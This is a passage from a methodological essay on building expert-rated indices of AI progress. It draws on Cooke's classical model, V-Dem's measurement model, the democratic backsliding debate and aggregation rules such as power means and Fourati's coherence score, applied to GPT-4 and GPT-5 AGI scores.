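Panellists who discuss their judgements can spread both information and error. Baret and colleagues favoured discussion because nobody can follow every AI system, and sometimes only one panellist knows of a system that can do the task. But they warn that groups can become overconfident or drift towards an extreme, and that a dominant member can impose an opinion. The Singularity Index's panellists score independently, which avoids these problems but also prevents them from correcting one another's factual mistakes.

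The IDEA procedure looks like the best compromise for AI. Experts answer privately, discuss the facts and the meaning of the question, and then answer privately again. The OECD tried something similar, a Delphi survey with a three- or four-hour meeting, but no expert went back to revise their ratings, which is understandable for a survey of more than 100 questions. Organisers could ask the panel to re-rate only the disputed questions before the meeting ends.

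### Weighting experts by their results on test questions

Averaging treats every expert as equally good. Roger Cooke's *classical model* instead tests them, as Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers some *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the organisers will learn but the expert does not yet know. Experts give a range as well as a best guess, and the organisers then calculate a weight:

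1. They score calibration, meaning how plausible the expert's results would be if the stated probabilities were right. The true value should fall outside a 90% range about one time in ten. If it does so for seven questions out of ten, the probability of a result at least that bad is about nine in a million, and the expert scores almost zero.
2. They score information, which is higher for narrower ranges.
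3. They multiply the two scores to get the weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off.

Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by their performance on seed questions helps. In early tests this method, the classical model, beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that those tests used the model's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some seed questions and scores the panel on the rest. Robert Clemen did this for 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Other researchers found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance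 weighting, because an expert who did badly on the omitted question gets more weight when the panel is scored on it. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this analysis to 49 studies and found that it did better in 42.

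That is strong evidence that weighting improves the classical model's own score. But the weighted panels won because their ranges were narrower, and they were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54 on average). Someone who publishes a single number cares more about how close it is to the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' best guesses typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights did. These figures imply that combining ranges with equal weights gave errors only about 1.13 times as large as the weighted method, so most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and only a little from the weights.

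In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the experts' best guesses averaged 533. Combining their full ranges gave a median close to 200, whether or not some experts were given more weight. This would probably help less on a scale from 0 to 1, which limits how far too high anyone can guess.

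Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, and the shuffled panels almost never showed differences as large as the real ones, so skill does persist from question to question. Even so, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as other schemes or only slightly worse. In simulations with eight experts, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) finds that the optimised version of Cooke's model puts almost all the weight on one or two of them.

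Seed questions, such as what share of an unpublished test a new model will solve, would be easy to find for an AI index. But such questions come from areas with tests, and an expert who predicts coding scores well may know little about creativity. Baret and colleagues add that being tested may alienate experts. I would start by asking experts for ranges, which takes little effort, and use seed questions to check the panel before using them to weight each expert's judgments.

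### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose each expert's rating has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n ratings is then

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten experts, σ = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and independent errors (ρ = 0), the standard error of their average is 0.2/√10, or about 0.06. If ρ is 0.5, the variance is 0.004 × 5.5 = 0.022 and the standard error is about 0.15, so the average is less precise than that of two independent experts. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below σ√ρ, which is about 0.14 here, even with a thousand experts.

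The published spread does not reveal this, because a shared error moves every rating by the same amount. The expected variance between the ratings is σ²(1 − ρ), which shrinks as the shared error grows:

| Correlation of errors | Spread between ten experts | Standard error a reader would calculate | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

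The panel in the bottom row looks the most trustworthy but is the least accurate. Caruso acknowledges that panellists may share prior beliefs and offers the published spread as a partial remedy. The spread does not remedy this problem, and a narrow spread could make readers more confident when they should be less so.

The spread of experts' best guesses also leaves out each expert's uncertainty about their own answer, which a panel's organizers have to ask for separately. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and the uncertainty individual experts expressed made up the other 49%.

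Nobody knows ρ for a panel that rates AI, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Cooke and colleagues mention earlier research on panels in other fields, in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. Errors may be more strongly correlated on AI panels, because their members see the same demonstrations, read the same papers and mostly lack access to the same unreleased models. Seed questions would help to estimate ρ. If ten panellists all expect a new model to solve about 30% of an unpublished test and it solves 70%, they share an error of about 40 points, which nobody could have detected from their close agreement.

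## Correcting for differences between raters

Two experts can agree about what an AI system does and still rate it differently because one has a higher standard for level 3. This would matter little if the same people always rated the same things, but panels change, and readers cannot tell from an average or median whether a change in the score came from AI or from the panel.

Organisers can limit the comparison to raters who took part both times, as the OECD did with its six repeat raters. But this discards everyone else's answers, and it works only if the returning raters keep the same standards, which at least one of those six did not.

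Political scientists have worked on this problem for years, with far more data. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, uses more than 4,200 experts to rate countries on things like press freedom and the fairness of elections. About five experts typically rate each country in each year, and most rate only one country. Without a correction, a country with severe raters would look less democratic than it is.

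### How V-Dem turns ratings into scores

V-Dem asks experts to rate how free a country is from political killings by the state, from 0 (killings are systematic) to 4 (there are none). The levels in between use words such as "somewhat" and "mostly", so experts who agree about the facts may still choose different levels. Marquardt and Pemstein warn that a plain average of the ratings can be inaccurate, because experts differ both in how they interpret the scale and in how much they know.

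V-Dem uses an *ordinal item response model* instead. Item response models come from exams, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. "Ordinal" means that the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out how it works:

1. Each country has a true value z in each period, which nobody can observe directly.
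2. An expert perceives z + e, where e is a random error. The typical size of an expert's errors is σ, and a reliable expert has a small σ.
3. Each expert has personal thresholds τ₁, τ₂ and so on, which mark where one level ends and the next begins. The expert chooses the level whose thresholds enclose the perceived value.

The probability that an expert chooses level k is then

Pr(y = k) = Φ((τₖ − z)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − z)/σ)

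where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose an expert's level 3 runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the true value is 0. If σ is 0.25, the expert chooses level 3 about 95% of the time. If σ is 1, the figure is only 38%.

V-Dem estimates all the true values, thresholds and error sizes together. It draws 1,800 sets of values in proportion to how well they fit the ratings and the model's starting assumptions. For each country, V-Dem publishes the median score and a range that contains 68% of the draws. The range is wider when few experts rated the country or they disagreed.

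According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, users can be confident that a difference between two scores is not measurement error if their ranges do not overlap. This test is fairly weak. If two equally wide ranges barely miss overlapping, the scores differ by about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which implies a probability of about 92% that the higher score reflects a truly higher value. Pemstein and colleagues call the overlap test a reasonable rule of thumb but prefer to calculate the probability of a change from the draws.

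The model estimates each expert's reliability from their agreement with the others, and it gives less reliable experts less weight. This makes sense if most experts have good information about their country. It could work badly for AI, where sometimes only one panellist knows of a system that can do the task. That person's ratings would look like errors and get less weight.

### Vignettes and raters who cover several cases

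If Norway's experts rate only Norway and Chad's experts rate only Chad, nobody can tell whether Norway is more democratic or just has more lenient experts. V-Dem therefore needs experts on different countries to rate some of the same cases. Some experts rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several countries for a single year. But many experts reasonably do not want to judge countries they do not know well.

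Since 2016 V-Dem has also used *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented countries that name no place or date. Each vignette supplies all the facts needed to rate it, so if two experts place it at different levels, the reason is more likely to be their thresholds than their knowledge. V-Dem writes vignettes to fall near the boundaries between levels, where they are most useful for estimating an expert's thresholds. It replaces vignettes that experts order inconsistently, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of the vignettes for this reason.

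New V-Dem experts who rated only recent years seemed to judge them against recent decades, while earlier recruits had rated everything since 1900. V-Dem now asks newcomers to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their ratings of recent years have since moved closer to those of the longer-serving experts. An AI panel could have the same problem with members who have used only recent language models.

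Experts who leave a panel can also differ from those who stay. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys experts about American democracy. Its paper *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that the experts who had answered only one or two surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate. A panel that gradually loses its occasional members could become more optimistic without anyone changing their mind.

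### Two AI systems, three raters and one vignette

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate AI systems from 1 to 5. Ana and Ben know system A, Chloe knows system B, and all three rate the same vignette.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 3 | – | 3.5 |
| System B | – | – | 3 | 3.0 |
| Vignette | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |

Ana and Ben each put System A at the same level as the vignette, while Chloe put System B one level above it. System A still has the higher average because Chloe is a more severe rater.

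Suppose the vignette is at 0 on the underlying scale and every level is one unit wide. Ana's level 4, Ben's level 3 and Chloe's level 2 all run from −0.5 to 0.5, and Chloe's level 3 runs from 0.5 to 1.5. If no rater makes errors, A lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and B lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the correction reverses the ranking.

The reversal is far from certain when raters make errors. If the model initially treats A and B as equally good (a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and each rater's typical error is as large as one level, the probability that B is better is about 70%. If the errors are half as large, it is about 88%. Publishing only the corrected ranking would hide this uncertainty.

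The example also assumes that we know the thresholds, which one vignette can't establish. If Ana's level 4 and Ben's level 3 both extended up to 2, A could be better than B after all. Several vignettes at different points on the scale would narrow the range of possible thresholds.

When raters share few cases, the result depends heavily on the model's starting assumptions. V-Dem once tried starting every country at the middle of the scale. The Netherlands' score for political killings then got worse in 2013 and 2014, even though this was the only period in which all its raters agreed that there were none. V-Dem now starts from the average raw rating, weighted by how confident the experts said they were, and adjusts it where the data show that raters differ. With too few vignettes and shared cases, the corrected score is therefore close to the plain average it was meant to replace.

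### The dispute over experts' pessimism

V-Dem's worldwide average for electoral democracy peaked in 2012 and then declined modestly. In 2024, Little and Meng asked in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* whether some of the decline came from the experts themselves. They collected indicators that require little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, the winner's share of the vote and whether the constitution limits a leader's terms. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as in the late 1990s. In 2020, an index of twelve such indicators was close to its highest level ever. Among measures outside the index, the number of journalists jailed by governments rose, but the number murdered fell.

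Little and Meng proposed that experts might all have become gloomier together. In their model,

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

News coverage of democratic decline had grown sharply. Experts might therefore hear about more abuses even if the number stayed the same, or judge the same abuse more harshly. V-Dem's model can't correct for this because it holds each expert's standards constant.

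V-Dem's researchers replied that elected leaders now weaken democracy in subtler ways, such as pressuring courts and the press, which indicators based on elections miss. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, pointed out that the index of twelve indicators gave China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, using data on only four of them, all easy to satisfy. Little and Meng had warned against using the index for single countries, but an index with this flaw is poor evidence that democracy held steady overall. Little and Meng's finding about elections is harder to dismiss, because leaders who had become better at quietly undermining democracy should have been winning more often.

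Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of pessimism in the ratings. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral democracy score clearly fell in 32 countries and rose in 11, with no clear change in more than 100. General pessimism should have lowered scores more evenly, so this pattern counts against a uniform bias. Pessimism might still affect ratings only for countries where the evidence is ambiguous.

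They also found that fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their earlier ratings, and that those who did had not become consistently more negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an expert who becomes stricter but leaves the old ratings alone creates the false decline that Little and Meng describe. Revising the old ratings to match the new standard would have removed that decline.

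In an experiment reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) asked 334 V-Dem experts how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in their own countries. About half got the worldwide question first, so that it would be on their minds. Overall, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Those who got the worldwide question first rated the trend in their own country 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could explain (95% interval −0.11 to 0.02). They also rated the trend in local restaurant quality 0.08 lower, which was statistically significant.

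The experiment is good evidence that a reminder of global trends has little effect on how these experts see their own country. But both groups had lived through the same decade of news, so comparing them can't show how that news affected their standards.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' views of global democracy with how their ratings had changed between about 2012 and 2023. On questions that feed into V-Dem's liberal democracy index, the change was higher for the most optimistic experts than for the most pessimistic, by 0.09 of the rating scale. They consider this difference too small to matter much, but the average decline in those ratings was only 0.03. The experts' average view of the world was 0.18 on a scale from 0 (most pessimistic) to 1 (most optimistic), where 0.5 means no change. If they had been neutral, the same relationship would predict ratings about 0.09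 × (0.5 − 0.18) = 0.03 higher, which would cancel the whole decline. A small pessimistic bias could therefore explain the decline, but this does not prove that it did, because experts who see their own country getting worse may conclude that the rest of the world is too.

In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng noted that nobody had disputed their finding that electoral competition had held steady, and that none of the tests in the exchange directly addressed a bias that changes over time. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues had scored countries from observable facts in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* and saw evidence of decline. Little and Meng replied that this decline was well within the margin of error and that the trend was almost identical to their own. The exchange settled that the expert ratings had fallen a little and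 the electoral indicators had not, but it did not settle why they differed.

### A bias that every rater shares

Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter together, V-Dem's model would probably be unable to adjust. An AI index would have the same problem if every rater's perception of AI rose by the same amount b, so that each perceived z + b + e. Unbiased raters would give the same ratings if AI had really improved by b, so it is impossible to distinguish the two cases using only ratings of AI, however many raters there are.

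Repeating the same vignettes in every round would solve part of the problem. If the whole panel becomes stricter, it will give the same vignette a lower level than before, and analysts can measure the shift. But a vignette supplies the facts, so it can't show whether raters are wrong about the facts of real systems. If the whole panel believes a staged demonstration of a robot, it will rate the vignettes as before but rate the robot too high, and someone would have to test the robot to discover the error.

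Press coverage and company announcements could influence AI panels, as Little and Meng suspect news of democratic decline influenced V-Dem's experts. V-Dem's researchers could check whether scores had moved together across many countries. A panel that rates only the most advanced AI systems can't make that comparison, but it could compare domains. If ratings for robotic manipulation rose as fast as those for language in a year when robots did no better on physical tests, raters' enthusiasm would be a plausible explanation.

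### What an AI index would need

V-Dem can estimate its experts' thresholds because it has thousands of experts rating many countries over more than a century. An index of "current AI" has only one case per round. Suppose ten panellists place AI on a five-level scale in three rounds. That gives 30 ratings to estimate 53 unknowns, made up of four thresholds and an error size for each panellist, plus AI's level in each round. The model would still give estimates, but the analyst's starting assumptions would largely determine them.

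Raters for the Singularity Index give scores from 0 to 1, so the index could use a simpler model in which each rater shifts the scores up or down and stretches them by some amount. That model still has three unknowns per rater, or 33 in all.

The remedy is to rate individual systems, weak ones as well as strong ones, and to treat the best system's score as the frontier. If 15 experts each rated 12 systems and four vignettes, they would supply 240 ratings for 91 unknowns, which might support a rough estimate. Before fitting the model, an index would need:

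- every expert's separate ratings, with a permanent anonymous code so that analysts can follow the same person between rounds
- systems that many of the experts have used, spread widely enough to bring all the levels into play
- vignettes near each boundary between levels, repeated without changes
- several rounds with many returning experts, and newcomers who also rate some older systems.

V-Dem already publishes its experts' separate ratings, but neither the OECD nor Frontier Watch does.

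A developer can store a model so that raters can use exactly the same version five years later, whereas nobody can revisit the Netherlands of 1950. A stored model would be a better anchor than a vignette because raters could check what it does. It would still have to be a model they did not already think of as outdated.

Vignettes for AI would be harder to write than V-Dem's. For the OECD's Language scale, one might describe a system that converses well in 40 languages but reasons poorly, and another that reasons well in only two. Experts would probably disagree about which deserves the higher level. V-Dem would replace vignettes that produced such disagreement, but here it would suggest that the scale combines at least two abilities. A model with a single true value z would then be wrong for the scale.

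Monthly surveys like those the OECD planned would also add less information than their number suggests. V-Dem treats any stretch of years in which none of a country's experts changes a rating as a single observation, because experts tend to judge whole periods at once. Twelve identical monthly ratings should likewise count as roughly one. An index also should not smooth its results heavily to make up for scarce data. When V-Dem tried linking each year's score to the previous year's, Germany's high post-war scores raised its scores for the Holocaust years, even though every rater had given those years the lowest rating. In an AI index, the same method would make a sudden advance look gradual.

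The workload may be the biggest obstacle. Sixteen ratings on each of the OECD's nine scales would come to 144 per expert. Pemstein and colleagues are investigating whether experts could compare cases in pairs, which is easier than assigning levels. Language models could also supply cheap extra ratings. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* reports that ratings from two models largely matched those of V-Dem's experts for many countries. However, language models are trained on much the same published material that experts read, so their ratings may well share the experts' biases.

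A panel of ten or fifteen raters would do better to take a simpler precaution and have everyone, including newcomers, also rate AI as it stood in the previous round.

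## Combining domains into one number

A panel's ratings give only one score per domain, even if they need no correction. To report that AI has covered 57% of the distance to general intelligence, the organisers also have to put the domains on a common scale, weight them, choose a rule for combining them, and decide where 0% and 100% lie. These decisions can change the result as much as the ratings can, although none of them is a judgement about what AI can do.

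### Why five levels are not five equal steps

The OECD's levels for AI are ordinal, with no fixed distance between them, so any five increasing numbers would work equally well as labels. Averaging the levels, however, treats every step as the same size.

Suppose an index rates two AI systems in three domains. System A is at level 3 in all three, and System B is at levels 2, 2 and 4.

| Numbers given to levels 1 to 5 | Average of A | Average of B |
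|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

The second set of numbers makes the upper steps larger, which is reasonable if the last steps to human ability are the hardest. B now scores higher, although no expert has changed a rating. The same relabelling lowers the combined score for the OECD's nine November 2024 ratings from 36% to 16% of the way up the scale.

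The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises that a weighted average is generally meaningful only if the components are on interval scales with a common unit, so that equal differences represent equal amounts. The OECD's decision not to total its AI ratings is consistent with that advice.

Some results hold under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. If one system is at least as high as another in every domain, its average can't be lower. The median also stays at the same level. The median of the nine OECD ratings is level 2, though it would rise to level 3 if a single scale moved up from 2.

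### What a share of the distance requires

A share of the distance is

(current position − start) / (endpoint − start)

Water that has warmed from 20°C to 60°C is halfway from its starting temperature to its boiling point of 100°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But dividing the current temperature by the boiling point gives 60% in Celsius and 66% in Fahrenheit, because neither scale's zero means "no heat". The OECD handbook has a similar example, in which a country's score rises over time if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls if they are in Fahrenheit.

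The starting point for AI could be no ability at all, the first computer programs, or the systems of the year the index began. If AI is at 60 on a scale that ends at 100, it has covered 60% of the distance from a starting point of 0 but only 33% from a starting point of 40. Caruso equates 1.0 on the Singularity Index with the threshold of superintelligence but does not explain what 0 stands for, so panellists have to choose both ends themselves.

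The scale's endpoint also has to stay fixed from year to year. A common way to put components on one scale is to set the worst observed case to 0 and the best to 1. This works for ranking countries, but the best AI system would score 1 every year, so the index could never show progress. Organisers can instead keep the first year's range, but systems that later exceed it will score above 1.

Revising an index can also change its scale. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis added harder tests to its index in September 2026, which lowered almost every score by about six points. The firm re-scored its older models, so scores within the new version are still comparable. Epoch AI's benchmark-based index uses a point scale with no endpoint, so Epoch can report a rise of 14 points a year without claiming to know how many points are left.

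The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues has clearer endpoints, since a system that fails every task gets 0 and one that passes them all gets 100. Its weakness is its units. The weights within each domain, which Fourati (2025) lists in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, imply that planning, moving a mouse pointer quickly and keeping a musical beat are each worth one point out of 100. It is hard to believe that these are equal steps toward general intelligence.

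Extrapolating from the total score can be misleading because progress differs between domains. GPT-4 scored 27 in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025. At that rate of 15 points a year, the remaining 43 points would take about three years. But 23 of them were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 had gained nothing over GPT-4. Those 23 points could take much longer than the previous 30, or a single advance in memory could add ten of them at once.

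### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

Imagine one system that scores 0.8 in four domains and 0.1 in a fifth, and another that scores 0.6 in all five. Which of them is better depends on how far a strength may compensate for a weakness. The usual rules all belong to one family, the power means:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

where the s's are the domain scores and a lower p penalises weak domains more. At p = 0 the formula itself breaks down, and its limit is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root.

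| Rule | p | Four at 0.8, one at 0.1 | All at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean is easy to explain, and a gain in any domain raises it. It assumes that an extra unit in one domain is worth the same whatever the other scores are. Such an assumption fails in an ecological example from the OECD handbook, where several acidifying pollutants together do far more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Abilities can also interact, since better planning is presumably worth more to a system that can remember its plan.

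Under the geometric mean, equal percentage gains count equally, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. A developer trying to raise its score therefore has more reason to work on its weakest domain, whereas under an arithmetic mean it would do best to pursue whichever points are easiest to gain. The geometric mean also requires a true zero in every domain, because adding a constant to the scores in one domain changes the percentages.

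The lowest domain score is the right summary for a job that requires every ability, but it is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage, so the lowest score would show no improvement between 2023 and 2025.

### GPT-5 at 57% and at 24%

Fourati objects that the arithmetic mean lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential. Part of this objection seems to apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who test narrow abilities so that a system can't get by on compensating strategies, but then add up the results in a way that lets high scores offset low ones.

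Fourati's alternative does not choose one value of p. It averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The calculation first raises any domain score below 0.000001 to that value, because a zero would reduce the geometric and harmonic means to zero. Fourati applied this method to a published set of domain scores that adds up to 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the current table of Hendrycks and colleagues.

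| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Much of the fall from 58% to 24% comes from GPT-5's only zero, in memory storage, and from the floor value that replaces it. If the floor were 0.01, so that a complete failure counted as 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% instead of 16%, and its coherence score would be about 36%. With a floor of one in a trillion, the geometric mean would be 4%. Fourati chose the floor to keep the arithmetic stable and regards it as too small to affect the scores, but that is true only of the other nine domains.

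Fourati's main argument is that human abilities depend on one another. For example, people with poor working memory tend to reason less well. I don't think this justifies the penalty. If a weak memory limits GPT-5's reasoning, its score of 7 out of 10 on the reasoning tests should already reflect that. Lowering the total again counts the same weakness twice, except where the tests are too short to expose it. That exception may be important, because a system with no lasting memory can do well on brief puzzles and still be unable to hold a job for a month.

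The penalty also applies equally to every domain. Suppose a deaf person scores 0 for auditory processing and full marks in the other nine domains. Their arithmetic mean is 90%, but their coherence score is about 38%. Few people would accept that this person is less than halfway to general intelligence. A rule that singled out the abilities on which others depend would avoid this result, but researchers would have to show which abilities those are in machines.

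Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is very weak evidence, because the percentage of questions a system gets right depends on how hard the questions are. A critic could defend the 58% by choosing an easier test.

The arithmetic mean and Fourati's measure both give 100% only to a system with full marks in every domain, so they set the same threshold for AGI. They differ only in how they score systems that fall short, and the published domain scores can't show which method is right. The arithmetic mean seems the better measure of how much of the list of domains AI has completed. A measure like Fourati's better reflects how far one would trust a system with work that draws on the whole list, but it should not depend on a floor with no empirical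 basis.

### Why a weight is not a domain's real influence

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their domains equally to give priority to breadth. Equal weighting still involves a judgment, because the score depends on how the subject is divided into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory (working memory, storage and retrieval). If these were merged into one and the resulting eight domains had equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 65%.

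Some organisers ask experts to set an index's weights. In a *budget allocation*, each expert distributes 100 points among the components, and the organisers average the results. The OECD handbook suggests at most 10 to 12 components, since longer lists overload people. It recommends experts on the whole subject over specialists in one component, because a roboticist, for example, might give robotics too much weight. The OECD also took advice on weights from an expert group when it built its fiscal advocacy index.

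In a weighted average, the weights act as exchange rates between domains, but experts who distribute points are thinking about importance. If reasoning has a weight of 0.4 and autonomy 0.2, a gain of 0.1 in reasoning cancels a loss of 0.2 in autonomy. For an AI index, it would be better to ask the panel about such exchanges directly. If the experts find the question absurd, that is a reason not to use an average.

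A weight also does not determine how much a component affects the results. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a component's real influence by the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed:

S = V(E[y | x]) / V(y)

where y is the index and x the component. When the two have a straight-line relationship, S is the square of their correlation.

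Their example is a dean who rates academics on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. If publications vary much more between people than the other two do (a variance of 7 against 1 and 1) and the three are unrelated, publications account for 78% of the differences in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, but the shares of unrelated components have to add up to 100%.)

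Giving all three domains the same variance does not fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, S is 0.66 for teaching and for administration but 0.23 for publications. Academics who score well on teaching tend to score well on administration too, so publications have about a third of the influence of teaching despite their equal weight.

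Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including two versions of the Human Development Index and two university rankings. The weights rarely matched the components' actual influence on the index. In most cases, because of correlations between components, no set of positive weights could achieve the intended balance.

The AGI score shows the same effect over time. Each domain nominally counts for 10% of the score, but reasoning accounted for 7 points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4. Mathematics and auditory processing accounted for 6 each, general knowledge for 1, and three domains for none.

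In an expert-rated index, a domain's score can also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the Singularity Index gave reasoning a weight of 40% and computing power 15% (the real weights are not public). If the panel's score for reasoning typically moved by 0.02 between rounds and its score for computing power by 0.10, reasoning would move the index by 0.008 and computing power by 0.015, nearly twice as much despite its smaller weight. If panellists were less sure how to rate computing power, much of that movement would be noise.

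The result also depends on whether the domains are combined before or after taking the median across experts. Suppose three experts rate two equally weighted domains, and the first gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8, the second 0.8 and 0.2, and the third 0.2 and 0.2. Their average scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the median expert's average is 0.5. But the median score in each domain is 0.2, so averaging the domain medians gives 0.2. Caruso promised a median without specifying which of these methods would be used.

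### Testing how much the choices matter

Since no choice of scale, weights or rule is uniquely correct, the OECD handbook advises developers to vary them and publish the range of results. The tests should cover:

- leaving out components one at a time
- different ways of putting components on a common scale
- other plausible weights and ways of obtaining them
- arithmetic, geometric and non-compensatory rules
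- known errors and gaps in the data.

Developers should vary these choices together, since one can alter the effect of another. The handbook demonstrates this on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which ranked countries on eight indicators such as patents and years of schooling. Across thousands of random combinations, the 23 countries moved an average of almost three places from their original ranks. South Korea fell from fifth to sixteenth when a geometric mean replaced the arithmetic mean.

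The combining rule alone accounted for about 25% of the variation in how far the rankings shifted, omitting an indicator for 15%, and the choice of which expert's weights to use for 7%. About half came from combinations of choices, which testing one choice at a time would have missed. When the analysts always used an arithmetic mean, the rankings became much more stable, and the weights and the choice of expert became the main sources of uncertainty.

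The scaling method made almost no difference, but the test only shifted and stretched numerical data. It did not try unequal steps between levels, so the result does not show that averaging expert levels is sound.

Similar tests are easy to run on GPT-5's published domain scores, using the version that adds up to 57:

| Choice | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Ten equal weights, arithmetic mean | 57% |
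| Without memory storage | 63% |
| Without mathematics | 52% |
| Three memory domains merged into one | 65% |
| Any weights between 5% and 15% | 44% to 71% |
| Coherence score | 23% |
| Coherence score with a floor of 0.01 | 36% |

The ranking is far more reliable than the percentages. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so GPT-4 cannot come out ahead under any set of weights or any of the rules above. It is safe to conclude that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, but whether it is more than halfway to AGI depends on the rule and the weights.

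Neither the OECD's AI project nor Frontier Watch has published tests of this kind. The OECD needs them less because it publishes no total. Running them on the Singularity Index would take little effort because they use answers the panel has already given.

### Computing power as an input

The OECD handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. Its example is an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. If the index is meant to measure how well a country innovates, it should use only the number of new products, or that number per unit of spending.

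The Singularity Index counts infrastructure and computing power as a domain. If two systems do equally well at every task but one needs ten times as much computing power, an index that gives a higher score for more computing power would rank that system higher, while one that measured output per unit of input would rank it lower. Computing power also improves performance in the other domains, so a score that includes it counts some progress twice.

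One argument for including capacity is that a company with enough chips can run a million copies of a system, which together can do things that one copy can't. If the construct is what AI can achieve in the world as a whole, capacity is part of it. But the index could then measure what the copies accomplish together, which would also show whether they interfere with each other.

Including inputs in the index also causes a problem when the index is later compared with those inputs. If it includes investment in data centres, for example, its design will produce a correlation with that investment. The handbook recommends removing the shared component before calculating the correlation.

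### A profile or a single number

The OECD handbook describes a long-running dispute over combining indicators. "Aggregators" believe that a single figure can capture something real, and that the press and policy makers will pay no attention without one. "Non-aggregators" would choose a good set of indicators and leave them uncombined, because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook does not take a side, but it says that the public and policy makers rarely read the notes on method, which strengthens the case against a number that needs several caveats.

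I think those who oppose combining AI's scores into one number are mostly right. A country that does well on one part of a development index tends to do well on the others, so a total loses relatively little information. AI's abilities have been far more uneven, and people who use an index need different parts of it. A school system deciding what to teach, for example, has little use for a total that partly reflects how well robots fold laundry. Even Fourati, who proposes a new total, recommends publishing it beside the arithmetic mean and warns that no single number can capture intelligence.

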